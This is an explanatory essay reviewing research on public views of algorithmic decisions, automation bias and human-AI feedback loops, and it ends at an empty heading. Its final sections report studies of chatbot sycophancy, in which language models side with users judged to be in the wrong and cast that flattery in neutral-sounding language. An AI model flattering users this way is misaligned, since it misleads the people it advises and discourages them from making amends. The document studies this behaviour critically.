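Customers who suspect that a bank's algorithm is biased can try another bank, but they can't switch to a different tax office or police force. Governments therefore need some support from people who did not choose the algorithms and rarely see them in use. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) builds on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler that links the perceived fairness of a procedure to compliance with the law and to legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide. Someone who loses a dispute over a parking fine is more likely to pay the next one without contesting it if she thinks the office considered her case properly.

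In this research, people judge a procedure partly by how officials reach decisions (neutrally, openly and with care for accuracy) and partly by whether officials treat people with dignity. An algorithm could do well on the first criterion but badly on the second. A woman whose benefit claim goes through a computer program may be sure that nobody held her accent against her, and still feel that the office treated her as a data point.

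### Police patrols, school places and refugees

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about three public decisions. A police officer had to decide where to send patrols based on the risk of violent crime in different areas. A school board had to choose applicants based on their chances of graduating. An immigration officer had to assign refugees to places where they were likely to find work.

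The researchers varied how much of the work a human did. Either an official decided alone, or an official always made a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's, or an official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes checked, or the algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out:

| Decision | Human alone | Human and algorithm both assess | Mostly algorithm | Algorithm alone |
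| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police patrols | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School places | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People liked full automation least, but not by much. Overall, it scored 0.25 points lower than a human deciding alone (a d of roughly 0.16), and every average was above the middle of the scale. People rated an official who mostly followed the algorithm about as highly as one who worked without it.

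Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. They expected two assessments to be more accurate than one, which accounted for much of the high fairness rating when the human and the algorithm both did the analysis. A second official might have raised the rating just as much, but the experiment had no version with two humans to test this. Expected accuracy explained little of the dislike of full automation. Participants expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 and 4.90), and the fairness gap stayed nearly the same size when the researchers took these ratings into account. Participants may have disliked full automation because it was the only version in which nobody could overrule the algorithm.

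The police were an exception, since people rated an officer's decision no fairer than the algorithm's and well below those of the other officials. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd. They also warn that full automation could lower compliance with the law, but they measured only ratings, and a difference of a quarter of a point seems unlikely to make people start breaking rules.

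### A lost job and a lost benefit

The gap was far wider in an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which the decision always went against a deserving person. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) presented two stories to 5,000 people chosen to represent the American population. In one, a very well-qualified job-seeker was rejected after sending a résumé and doing a video interview. In the other, an unemployed person who met the requirements for benefits lost them after being wrongly suspected of fraud. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read about either an AI algorithm or human staff.

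After each story came the question, "In your opinion, how fair or unfair was the decisionmaking process?" Participants then said whether they agreed with several criticisms of it. These are the percentages who called the process unfair or somewhat unfair, and who agreed with each criticism:

| View of the process | Job: algorithm | Job: human | Benefit: algorithm | Benefit: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
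| Unfair | 65 | 23 | 70 | 42 |
| May pick the wrong people or make too many errors | 80 | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| Not transparent | 60 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| May be biased against certain groups | 55 | 53 | 47 | 44 |

The last row matters most for perceived objectivity. People suspected the algorithm of bias about as often as they suspected the staff, but they were nearly three times as likely to call the hiring process unfair when an algorithm ran it. A three-point difference in suspected bias can't explain a 42-point difference in perceived unfairness. Doubts about accuracy are a more likely explanation, though they don't seem large enough to explain all of it.

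When Treyger and colleagues later asked whether humans or AI make better decisions in general, people favoured humans on accuracy and transparency, but a slight majority thought AI was less biased.

The benefit result is somewhat inflated because some participants had just read about a hiring algorithm. Of those participants, 74% called the benefit algorithm unfair, compared with 65% of those who had first read about human recruiters. But even 65% is far more than the roughly 40% who objected to human benefit staff. Treyger and colleagues suggest that people allow officials some mistakes but treat an algorithm's mistake as a sign that the whole process is flawed. That would help explain why the gap was so much smaller in the Max Planck experiment, where nobody learned of any mistake, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

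Non-Hispanic white participants penalised the algorithm more than other participants did. Their gap in perceived unfairness was 45 points for the job and 31 for the benefit, compared with 37 and 25 for everyone else.

### Algorithms that advise

People are more comfortable with algorithms that only advise. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) ran experiments on forecasts of political events and reoffending. Participants trusted algorithms quite highly compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithms or read that humans were just as good at the task. Several features of algorithms that worry scholars mattered little to participants. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) report in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that participants also trusted an expert and a computer together more than either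 alone.

This doesn't contradict the RAND results. A voter may think that a judge should look at a risk score but that the score alone should never be enough to send anyone to prison.

Some legal scholars worry that officials could exploit that trust by blaming the algorithm when things go wrong. Ozer and colleagues tested this with a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In the first experiment, which drew on two representative American samples, people blamed the judge slightly more, by 9% of the scale, if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided without advice. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. Ignoring an algorithm that had recommended prison increased blame of the judge by 6%.

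Both effects were small, and neither was significant in a second experiment. The safest reading is that following an algorithm did not protect the judge. There was some evidence that people blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm if they thought the judge had stopped exercising independent judgment.

### Choosing who shares out the money

In most of these experiments, people judged decisions about somebody else. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, instead let people choose who would decide about their own money. Participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). The researchers then paired them up, showed them what both had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them.

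The human was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people about what they considered fair. For example, if one partner had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of those people would have changed nothing, so the algorithm did the same with that probability.

Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected its impartiality to matter, so in one version they gave the human a possible reason for favouritism. Everyone, including the human who might decide, had picked one of two paintings at the start, and in this version they could see one another's choices. Such trivial groupings can make people favour their own side. But the share who chose the algorithm was almost the same, at 64%, and it differed little whether the human had picked the participant's painting or the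 partner's.

That is evidence against impartiality as the main reason, but the experiment involved only a mild threat of bias, based on whether strangers liked the same painting. A woman facing a sexist manager has much more reason to worry, and other experiments found that people do turn to an algorithm when they expect real prejudice. The students may also have liked that several hundred people were behind the algorithm's decision, instead of one.

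Once participants saw the results, they rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's comparable decisions on seven-point scales of both satisfaction and fairness.

The algorithm also made more decisions that were hard to justify. It drew a separate answer for each kind of token, so it might split what one partner had earned by effort but let the other keep all the winnings from a coin toss, a combination few people would consider fair. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions followed no consistent principle, compared with 3% of the humans', and an inconsistent decision lowered fairness ratings by 1.38 points whoever made it. This difference alone would lower the algorithm's average rating by (0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38, or about 0.14 points, on top of the quarter point.

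People can therefore choose an algorithm and still be less happy with what it does. They chose between two procedures without knowing how either would affect their earnings, but they gave their ratings after seeing a particular split. Losing tokens overall cut fairness ratings by 0.9 points, while getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no detectable difference. A government that wins a vote to automate some decision could still face complaints once people learn their own results.

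### Austria's job-seeker scores

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, wanted a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups by whether their chances of finding work were high, medium or low. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* explains that the system calculated each person's score from their employment history and personal characteristics. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that most of the help would go to the middle group and that advisers would make the final decisions. The AMS planned to introduce the system nationwide at the beginning of 2021.

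Critics objected that the scores depended on citizenship and sex. Whether the lower scores that Pethig and Kroenung describe hurt a woman depended on where her score fell. Suppose, with invented cut-offs, that scores below 30 are low and scores above 70 are high. If a man scores 32 and a woman with the same record scores 28, he gets a training course and she may not. If they score 72 and 68, she is in the middle group, which gets more help. Women who already had poor prospects had the most to lose.

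The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020 because it saw no adequate legal basis and considered the scores a prohibited form of automated profiling. This made the dispute about whether advisers or the computer would really decide. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a federal court sided with the AMS on 1 September 2025 because advisers could override the scores. The AMS had deleted its work, worth about €2.5 million, long before the ruling, and its head, Johannes Kopf, told reporters that it would not revive the system. He blamed public prejudgment and hostility to technology.

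*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the model, found a problem that would have remained even if every score had been correct and nobody had minded the use of sex. Moving help from people with low prospects to people with medium prospects would not have brought the efficiency gains the AMS expected. There was no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for those with low prospects. The model forecast people's chances of finding a job, which don't show how much a course would improve those chances. For example, someone whose chances rise from 20% to 35% gains more from a course than someone whose chances rise from 50% to 55%.

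### England's exam grades

In the same month that Austria's regulator acted, an algorithm caused a much bigger public dispute in England. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, adjusted teachers' assessments with a formula based partly on each school's earlier results. Nearly 40% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

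Ofqual had a reason for the formula, since teachers' assessments were more generous than exam results in earlier years. But a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade because of people she had never met. The two cases raised all three kinds of objection, in different proportions:

| Objection | Austria | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Scores did not show who would benefit from help | National totals looked plausible, but individual grades could be wrong |
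| Impartiality | Lower scores for women | Small classes, more common in private schools, kept more of their teachers' grades |
| Individual treatment | Would an adviser or the score decide? | Earlier students' results could pull down a grade |

The main public complaint in Austria was that the system was biased, while in England it was that students were not treated as individuals. English students could feel wronged without believing that anyone was prejudiced against them. However, the evidence from Austria is mostly about what critics and a regulator thought. It doesn't show how many Austrians agreed with them or had heard of the system.

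### What surveys ask

Opinion surveys can reach people who have no stake in such a dispute, but their answers depend on what the question leaves out. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey cited by Treyger and colleagues, 57% of Americans considered automated résumé screening not very fair or not at all fair, and 66% thought the same of automated analysis of video interviews. Pew's question did not mention a human alternative. In the RAND experiment, a similar share, 65%, objected to the hiring algorithm, but only 23% objected to human recruiters, so in that case the dislike was aimed at the algorithm. Pew's figures are also eight years old and predate modern chatbots, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

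A question about "AI" in general is even less informative. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications, most based on surveys. About two-fifths dealt with AI in general. In the more specific ones, people tended to support AI where it seemed to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and were more sceptical where it seemed to replace judgment or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. People often judged an institution's technology by how much they trusted the institution.

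Public support for algorithms can depend on the service. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Japanese residents trusted AI more with waste collection than with support for parents. It also cites a study which found that people preferred AI for services that affect nearly everyone, and humans for services that a few people request for themselves. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports a national American survey in which people were more accepting of algorithms in decisions designed to assist people.

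These patterns are hard to turn into a rule because they can conflict. Unemployment benefits assist people, which should increase support for using an algorithm, but each claimant requests them individually, which should increase support for a human decision-maker. A survey that asks only about "AI in welfare" leaves respondents free to focus on either feature.

### Perceived objectivity and support

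People who think an algorithm is objective tend to support it more, but they may also think it is more accurate, expect a better outcome from it, or trust the institution that uses it. None of the experiments above measured perceived objectivity together with all of these factors, so there is no reliable estimate of how much perceived objectivity alone contributes to support.

These studies suggest that beliefs about bias rarely decide whether people support decisions made by algorithm. In the RAND experiment, people suspected algorithms and humans of bias to nearly the same degree but rated their fairness very differently. In the redistribution experiment, the chance of favouritism didn't change which decision-maker people chose, and losing tokens affected their ratings much more than who had made the decision. In the study by Lima and colleagues, telling people that an algorithm treats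 groups equally did raise support, but it also changed other beliefs.

Impartiality probably matters more to people when they distrust the officials an algorithm would replace. This would fit the ratings of the police in the Max Planck experiment. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a study by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for enforcing traffic laws after seeing a picture suggesting that a city's police department employed too few Black officers.

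## When do people rely on algorithms too much?

Austria's federal court accepted the job-seeker scores because advisers could override them, but that safeguard works only if advisers do so in the right cases. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of a machine from disuse. Misuse means relying on it too much, for example by no longer checking what it does, and disuse means using it too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on an automatic navigation system that had failed, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

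Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse of automation on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose an engine-fire alarm detects every fire and goes off wrongly on 1 flight in 1,000. If a fire breaks out on 1 flight in 100,000, then 100,000 flights produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. Because about 99% of the alarms are false, crews will learn to ignore them.

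Designers and managers can also cause both problems by automating a job without considering how well people will do the remaining work. Parasuraman and Riley call this abuse. For example, a bank that gives its loan officers ten seconds to approve each score makes misuse very likely.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability, whether that reliability is high or low. Suppose a loan officer and an algorithm each predict whether 100 applicants will repay. The algorithm is right in 80 cases and the officer, working alone, in 70. Their errors are independent, so the officer is equally likely to be wrong about an applicant whether the algorithm is right or wrong.

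| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm right | 56 | 24 |
| Algorithm wrong | 14 | 6 |

If she always follows the algorithm, she gets 80 cases right. If she uses her own judgment in 25 cases picked at random, she gets 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.7, or 77.5, so trusting the algorithm every time would gain her only 2.5 cases. If she always knew which of the two to believe, she would get 94 right, missing only the 6 that both get wrong.

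Nobody can choose that well, but she can still do better than the algorithm. They disagree about 38 applicants, and the algorithm is right about 24 of them, so she should side with it unless she has a particular reason not to. If she overrides it in 10 of those 38 cases and is right in 7, she judges 84 applicants correctly (80 + 7 − 3), while someone who relies on the algorithm more, by always following it, judges 80 correctly.

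The officer has less to gain from overriding the algorithm if they both make the same mistakes, as they might if it was trained on her past decisions. If all 20 of its errors are among the 30 cases she gets wrong, overriding it can't bring her above 80 correct decisions.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the best-known experiment on it, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) had 80 students carry out tasks like those of an airline pilot. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a point on the map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could make mistakes and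 the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Overlooking a problem because the automation didn't report it is called an error of omission. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 65% of the time, which is called an error of commission, and nearly a quarter of them did so all six times.

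The published abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the whole task. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives results from which one can work out the average number of correct responses to each kind of event:

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
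| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a misleading prompt | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid was therefore useful, because watching the instruments while steering was hard. But it was right on 88 events, and the students who used it scored 88.7, almost exactly what they would have scored by obeying it every time. They gained almost nothing from the perfectly accurate instruments in front of them. The same would be true of the loan officer if she approved whatever the algorithm recommended and got 80 cases right.

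Surprisingly, these students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average. They also underestimated how often its recommendations were correct. A researcher who had measured only these beliefs would have concluded that the students trusted the aid too little.

### Failing to check

Someone who follows a computer's wrong advice may have seen a gauge that contradicted it and believed the computer instead, or may never have looked at the gauge. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine being a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, and each time they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

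When students could easily see both the computer and the gauges, they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but there was no general preference, with an average of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to 1 (always the computer). In a similar story about an overheating car, the average was −0.01. Skitka concludes that people make errors of commission because they don't check the other evidence, not because they check it and then discount it.

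That fits the students' behaviour in the simulator, but stating the reliability as a percentage also left little room for a mistaken belief about computers. People also don't always know what they have checked. Aviation Today reports that in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had been reminded before the flight that five other signs could confirm a fire, and afterwards they said that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in similar flights were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

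### Advice that fits a stereotype

People can also follow an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the study found no sign of automation bias.

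In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. The participants in these two experiments were not officials. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find the pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for detecting benefit fraud had just made officials more careful.

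Selective adherence can turn impartial advice into biased decisions. Suppose an even-handed algorithm predicts poor performance for 10 of 100 minority teachers and 10 of 100 other teachers, and a school dismisses 8 of the minority teachers it flagged but only 5 of the others. The school could truthfully say that the algorithm had recommended every dismissal, and an audit of the algorithm alone would not reveal this disparity.

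*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested a realistic mock system for predictive policing and found that police officers in the Netherlands trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. This selectiveness protects the public from some of the system's mistakes, but it also limits how much a good system can help. If the loan officer follows the algorithm only when it agrees with her, she gets 70 cases right, as many as she would without it.

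### Errors that outlast the algorithm

People need their own judgment to override an algorithm, and using the algorithm may change that judgment. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Everyone had to pass a practice round, and some then worked with a supposed AI that labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

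In two of the experiments, participants did part of the task with the AI and part without it, or worked alone throughout. These are the shares of the 40/60 samples that they got wrong:

| Order of work | First part | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

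People who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also made the same error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where the rule gave no answer. In Experiment 2, they classified an average of 2.9 of 5 such samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 among people who had always worked alone.

In Experiment 3, practising without the AI first did not protect people. Those who had made almost no errors on their own began making them as soon as the AI was introduced. Most participants reported noticing the AI's mistakes (58% in Experiment 2 and 81% in Experiment 3). *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a 2026 follow-up, found that a warning reduced the effect.

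Participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier and never found out which answers were correct. They may have treated the AI's labels as further instruction, which would be sensible for a beginner. A pathologist with years of training has more knowledge to check a wrong label against. The bias was also a consistent error about coloured dots, so the experiments don't show that people pick up prejudice about race or sex as easily.

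### Feedback loops

An algorithm can also learn a bias from people and pass it on in a stronger form. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

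The program amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If answers are unrelated to the faces but 53% of them are "sad", a program that always predicts "sad" will match 53% of them, while one that guesses evenly will match only 50%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it predicted "sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with the same percentage of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

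New participants then judged faces, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before they had seen any of the program's answers, they chose "sad" 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, they chose "sad" 61% of the time in their initial answers, before seeing the program's. When the researchers used people instead of the program, the bias did not grow.

Two further groups received a false description of the source, which separates the effect of the answers from the effect of the label:

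| Who gave the answers | Label that participants saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 33% |
| AI | Human | 17% |
| Humans | AI | 32% |
| Humans | Human | 11% |

The label on the answers affected whether people gave way far more than the answers did. People were two to three times as likely to give way when they thought they disagreed with an AI rather than a person. The label and the answers both affected the bias that built up over time. The share of "sad" responses reached about 55% when the answers people saw were either labeled as AI or produced by AI, and 61% when they were both.

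The program classified 66% of the sets correctly, slightly more than the original participants' 63%, although its bias was five times as large. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have had a small reason to defer to it, but would also have taken on its bias.

People also found it hard to tell when an algorithm had misled them. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right while working with three algorithms. One was accurate, one gave estimates about 25 percentage points too high, and one was erratic. The accurate algorithm improved participants' own estimates, and the biased one pushed them upwards. Glickman and Sharot measured these two influences as equally strong, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

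The effect extends to social judgments. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager. Pictures of abstract patterns had no such effect.

### Professionals and better systems

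Training and experience do not eliminate these errors. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, although people without the recommendations made unbiased decisions. They also cite a study in which clinicians were worse at choosing antidepressants with wrong advice than with no advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

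Diagnostic systems have improved since then, which changes the consequences of misusing them. If the loan officer's algorithm were right in 95 of 100 cases instead of 80, she would get 95 right by always following it and 98.5 by always knowing whom to believe. Blind reliance would therefore add at most 3.5 errors, compared with 14 before. But she would also see a wrong prediction only once in 20 cases, so she would have less practice at spotting one and less reason to expect it. The remaining errors could still be serious, particularly if they all affected the same kind of applicant.

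### Why people follow bad advice

None of these experiments measured whether people saw the algorithm as objective. That perception could lead to over-reliance, since someone who thinks a computer is logical and impartial may see no need to check it, but some of the results are hard to attribute to it. In the cockpit, the students had to choose between a computer and a set of gauges. Gauges are as impartial as a computer, so the belief that machines are more impartial than people can't explain why the students followed the computer. In the experiments on teachers, where impartiality did matter, the algorithm had no more influence than a human expert.

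Saving effort explains the cockpit results better, and it is often a good reason to rely on a machine. Suppose checking a prompt takes 30 seconds. Checking all 94 of the aid's prompts would then take 47 minutes, or about 8 minutes for each of the 6 misleading ones. That time is worth spending to avoid a needless engine shutdown, but not to avoid a dull film. However, the students with the aid didn't report that the task was easier or that they tried less hard, and they steered no better than the others. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use it elsewhere.

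People may also feel that they no longer have to check because the machine does it for them. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of commission, with a correlation of .66. The correlation was nearly as high (.59) for the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate, and a sample of 39 students is too small to tell which belief mattered more. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so those who felt accountable may already have been more careful. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

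The AI label in Glickman and Sharot's experiment most likely had an effect because people believed the system was more accurate. Impartiality, in the sense of not favouring anyone, hardly mattered because nobody stood to gain or lose from a judgment about 12 faces. Vicente and Matute's evidence is mixed. In their first two experiments, people who rated the AI as more accurate repeated more of its errors, but the third experiment found no such relationship. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify having done so.

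Even a precise measure of how accurate people think an algorithm is would not fully predict whether they rely on it. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) had 103 Americans repeatedly forecast a fund's return and then choose whether to invest in it. Some funds were run by a human and others by an algorithm, with nearly identical returns. This design separated the return people expected from the return they required before investing. A woman might forecast a 1% return from both managers but require more than 0.5% to invest with the human and more than 1.5% to invest with the algorithm. She would then invest only with the human, despite expecting the same return from both.

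On average, participants invested about equally often with both kinds of manager. Individual differences in this required return, which Fenneman and colleagues call the trust threshold, explained 48% of the variation in how much people favoured one kind over the other. Differences in forecasts explained 19%, and were uncorrelated with differences in the threshold. The 48% probably overstates the threshold's role, because the researchers calculated the threshold from the same investment decisions it was meant to explain, and the gap between the two percentages narrowed when they left out one unusual participant. The distinction between forecasts and thresholds is still useful because it shows how someone can rely on a system too much without overrating it. The students in the cockpit thought the aid was less reliable than it was, but they required so little of it that they followed it anyway.

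Thresholds also seem to depend on habit. Participants whose first manager was an algorithm went on to invest with algorithms 6.9 percentage points more often than with humans, while those who began with a human invested with algorithms 3.3 points less often. Fenneman and colleagues had not predicted this, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, people who start their careers with an algorithm may rely on it more than their older colleagues do, even if both groups think it is equally accurate.

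## Do people see AI chatbots as neutral?

Most of the algorithms in these experiments gave people a number, a label or a recommendation without discussing it. A chatbot gives reasons, answers objections and adapts to what the user has told it, so it can seem neutral both because it is a machine and for the same reasons that a calm, polite person does. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots' design features reinforce an "illusion of neutrality", which leads people to take their advice as settled even in ethics or politics, where there is no single neutral position.

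A chatbot can also be less impartial than a formula because it adapts to the user. A credit-scoring formula gives the same score to the same data, whoever submits it. But if two neighbours each describe their quarrel over a fence to the same chatbot, it may tell both that they were right. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy".

### Chatbots that take the user's side

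Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorse what users do. On general requests for advice, about 87% of the models' answers that took a clear side supported the user, compared with 39% of human answers. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases. The tests date from 2025, so newer models may have different rates.

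The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, such as a man who shared news of his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had just had a miscarriage. They read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. The table shows how much a supportive adviser changed the average rating, compared with a critical one, on scales of seven or eight points:

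| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Trust in ability | Moral trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, AI adviser | 2.07 | −1.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled AI or human | 1.55 | −1.04 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.03 | −0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Both kinds of trust, which the researchers measured with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, rose when the adviser took the participant's side.

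Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that people found supportive and critical versions of a chatbot objective at the same rate. The comparison comes from participants' written impressions rather than ratings. Some participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 7% of the comments on the supportive AI and 8% of those on the critical one mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias. The comments suggest that a chatbot can take the user's side and still seem objective, though most participants did not raise the subject.

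Neither the supportive chatbot nor the critical one was impartial, so anyone who called either of them objective was mistaken. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the supportive version to treat the user's actions as justified and the critical version to treat them as unjustified, before either had any information about the conflict.

People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to flatter as far more sycophantic than other chatbots (d = 2.32). But someone may notice that a chatbot is agreeable and still think its judgment is sound.

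### The effect of tone

According to Stanford University, the models rarely said outright that users were right and tended to express their support in academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

This impersonal style seems to make flattery more believable. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a neutral, machine-like style and a warm, chatty one. Taking the participant's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in the machine-like style and hardly at all in the warm one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes similar results from earlier experiments, in which flattery from a very friendly chatbot lowered trust because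 it seemed inauthentic. However, style made no detectable difference to whether participants felt they were in the right. A warmer chatbot might therefore look less trustworthy when it flatters people but still mislead them just as much.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people were worse at recognising a political chatbot's position when it disagreed with them, and suggested that its respectful tone may have made it seem less opposed to their views.

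People may trust a chatbot less even when it behaves more objectively. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that had an "objective" persona. Under pressure from a user, the objective version answered 82% of factual test questions correctly, and the ordinary one 60%. Yet people trusted the objective version less and found it less respectful and less satisfying. They saw its manner but probably had few chances to see how often it was right.

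### Perceived objectivity and influence

In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, supportive replies had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. For each additional unit of perceived objectivity in the statistical model, a supportive reply increased participants' feeling of being in the right by a further 0.72 points and reduced their willingness to make amends by a further 0.52.

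Those figures are correlations within an experiment and have the same weakness as the mediation analysis of women's job applications, because being persuaded may have shaped participants' opinions of the adviser. Suppose half of the participants accept whatever verdict they read and then call the adviser objective. Asked how far they were in the right, they rate themselves 6 out of 7 after a supportive reply and 2 after a critical one. The other half reject the verdict, call the adviser biased, and rate themselves 4 after either reply. Supportive and critical replies then produce ratings 4 points apart among people who see the adviser as objective and identical ratings among the rest, even though believing the adviser was objective influenced nobody.

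### Labelling advice as AI

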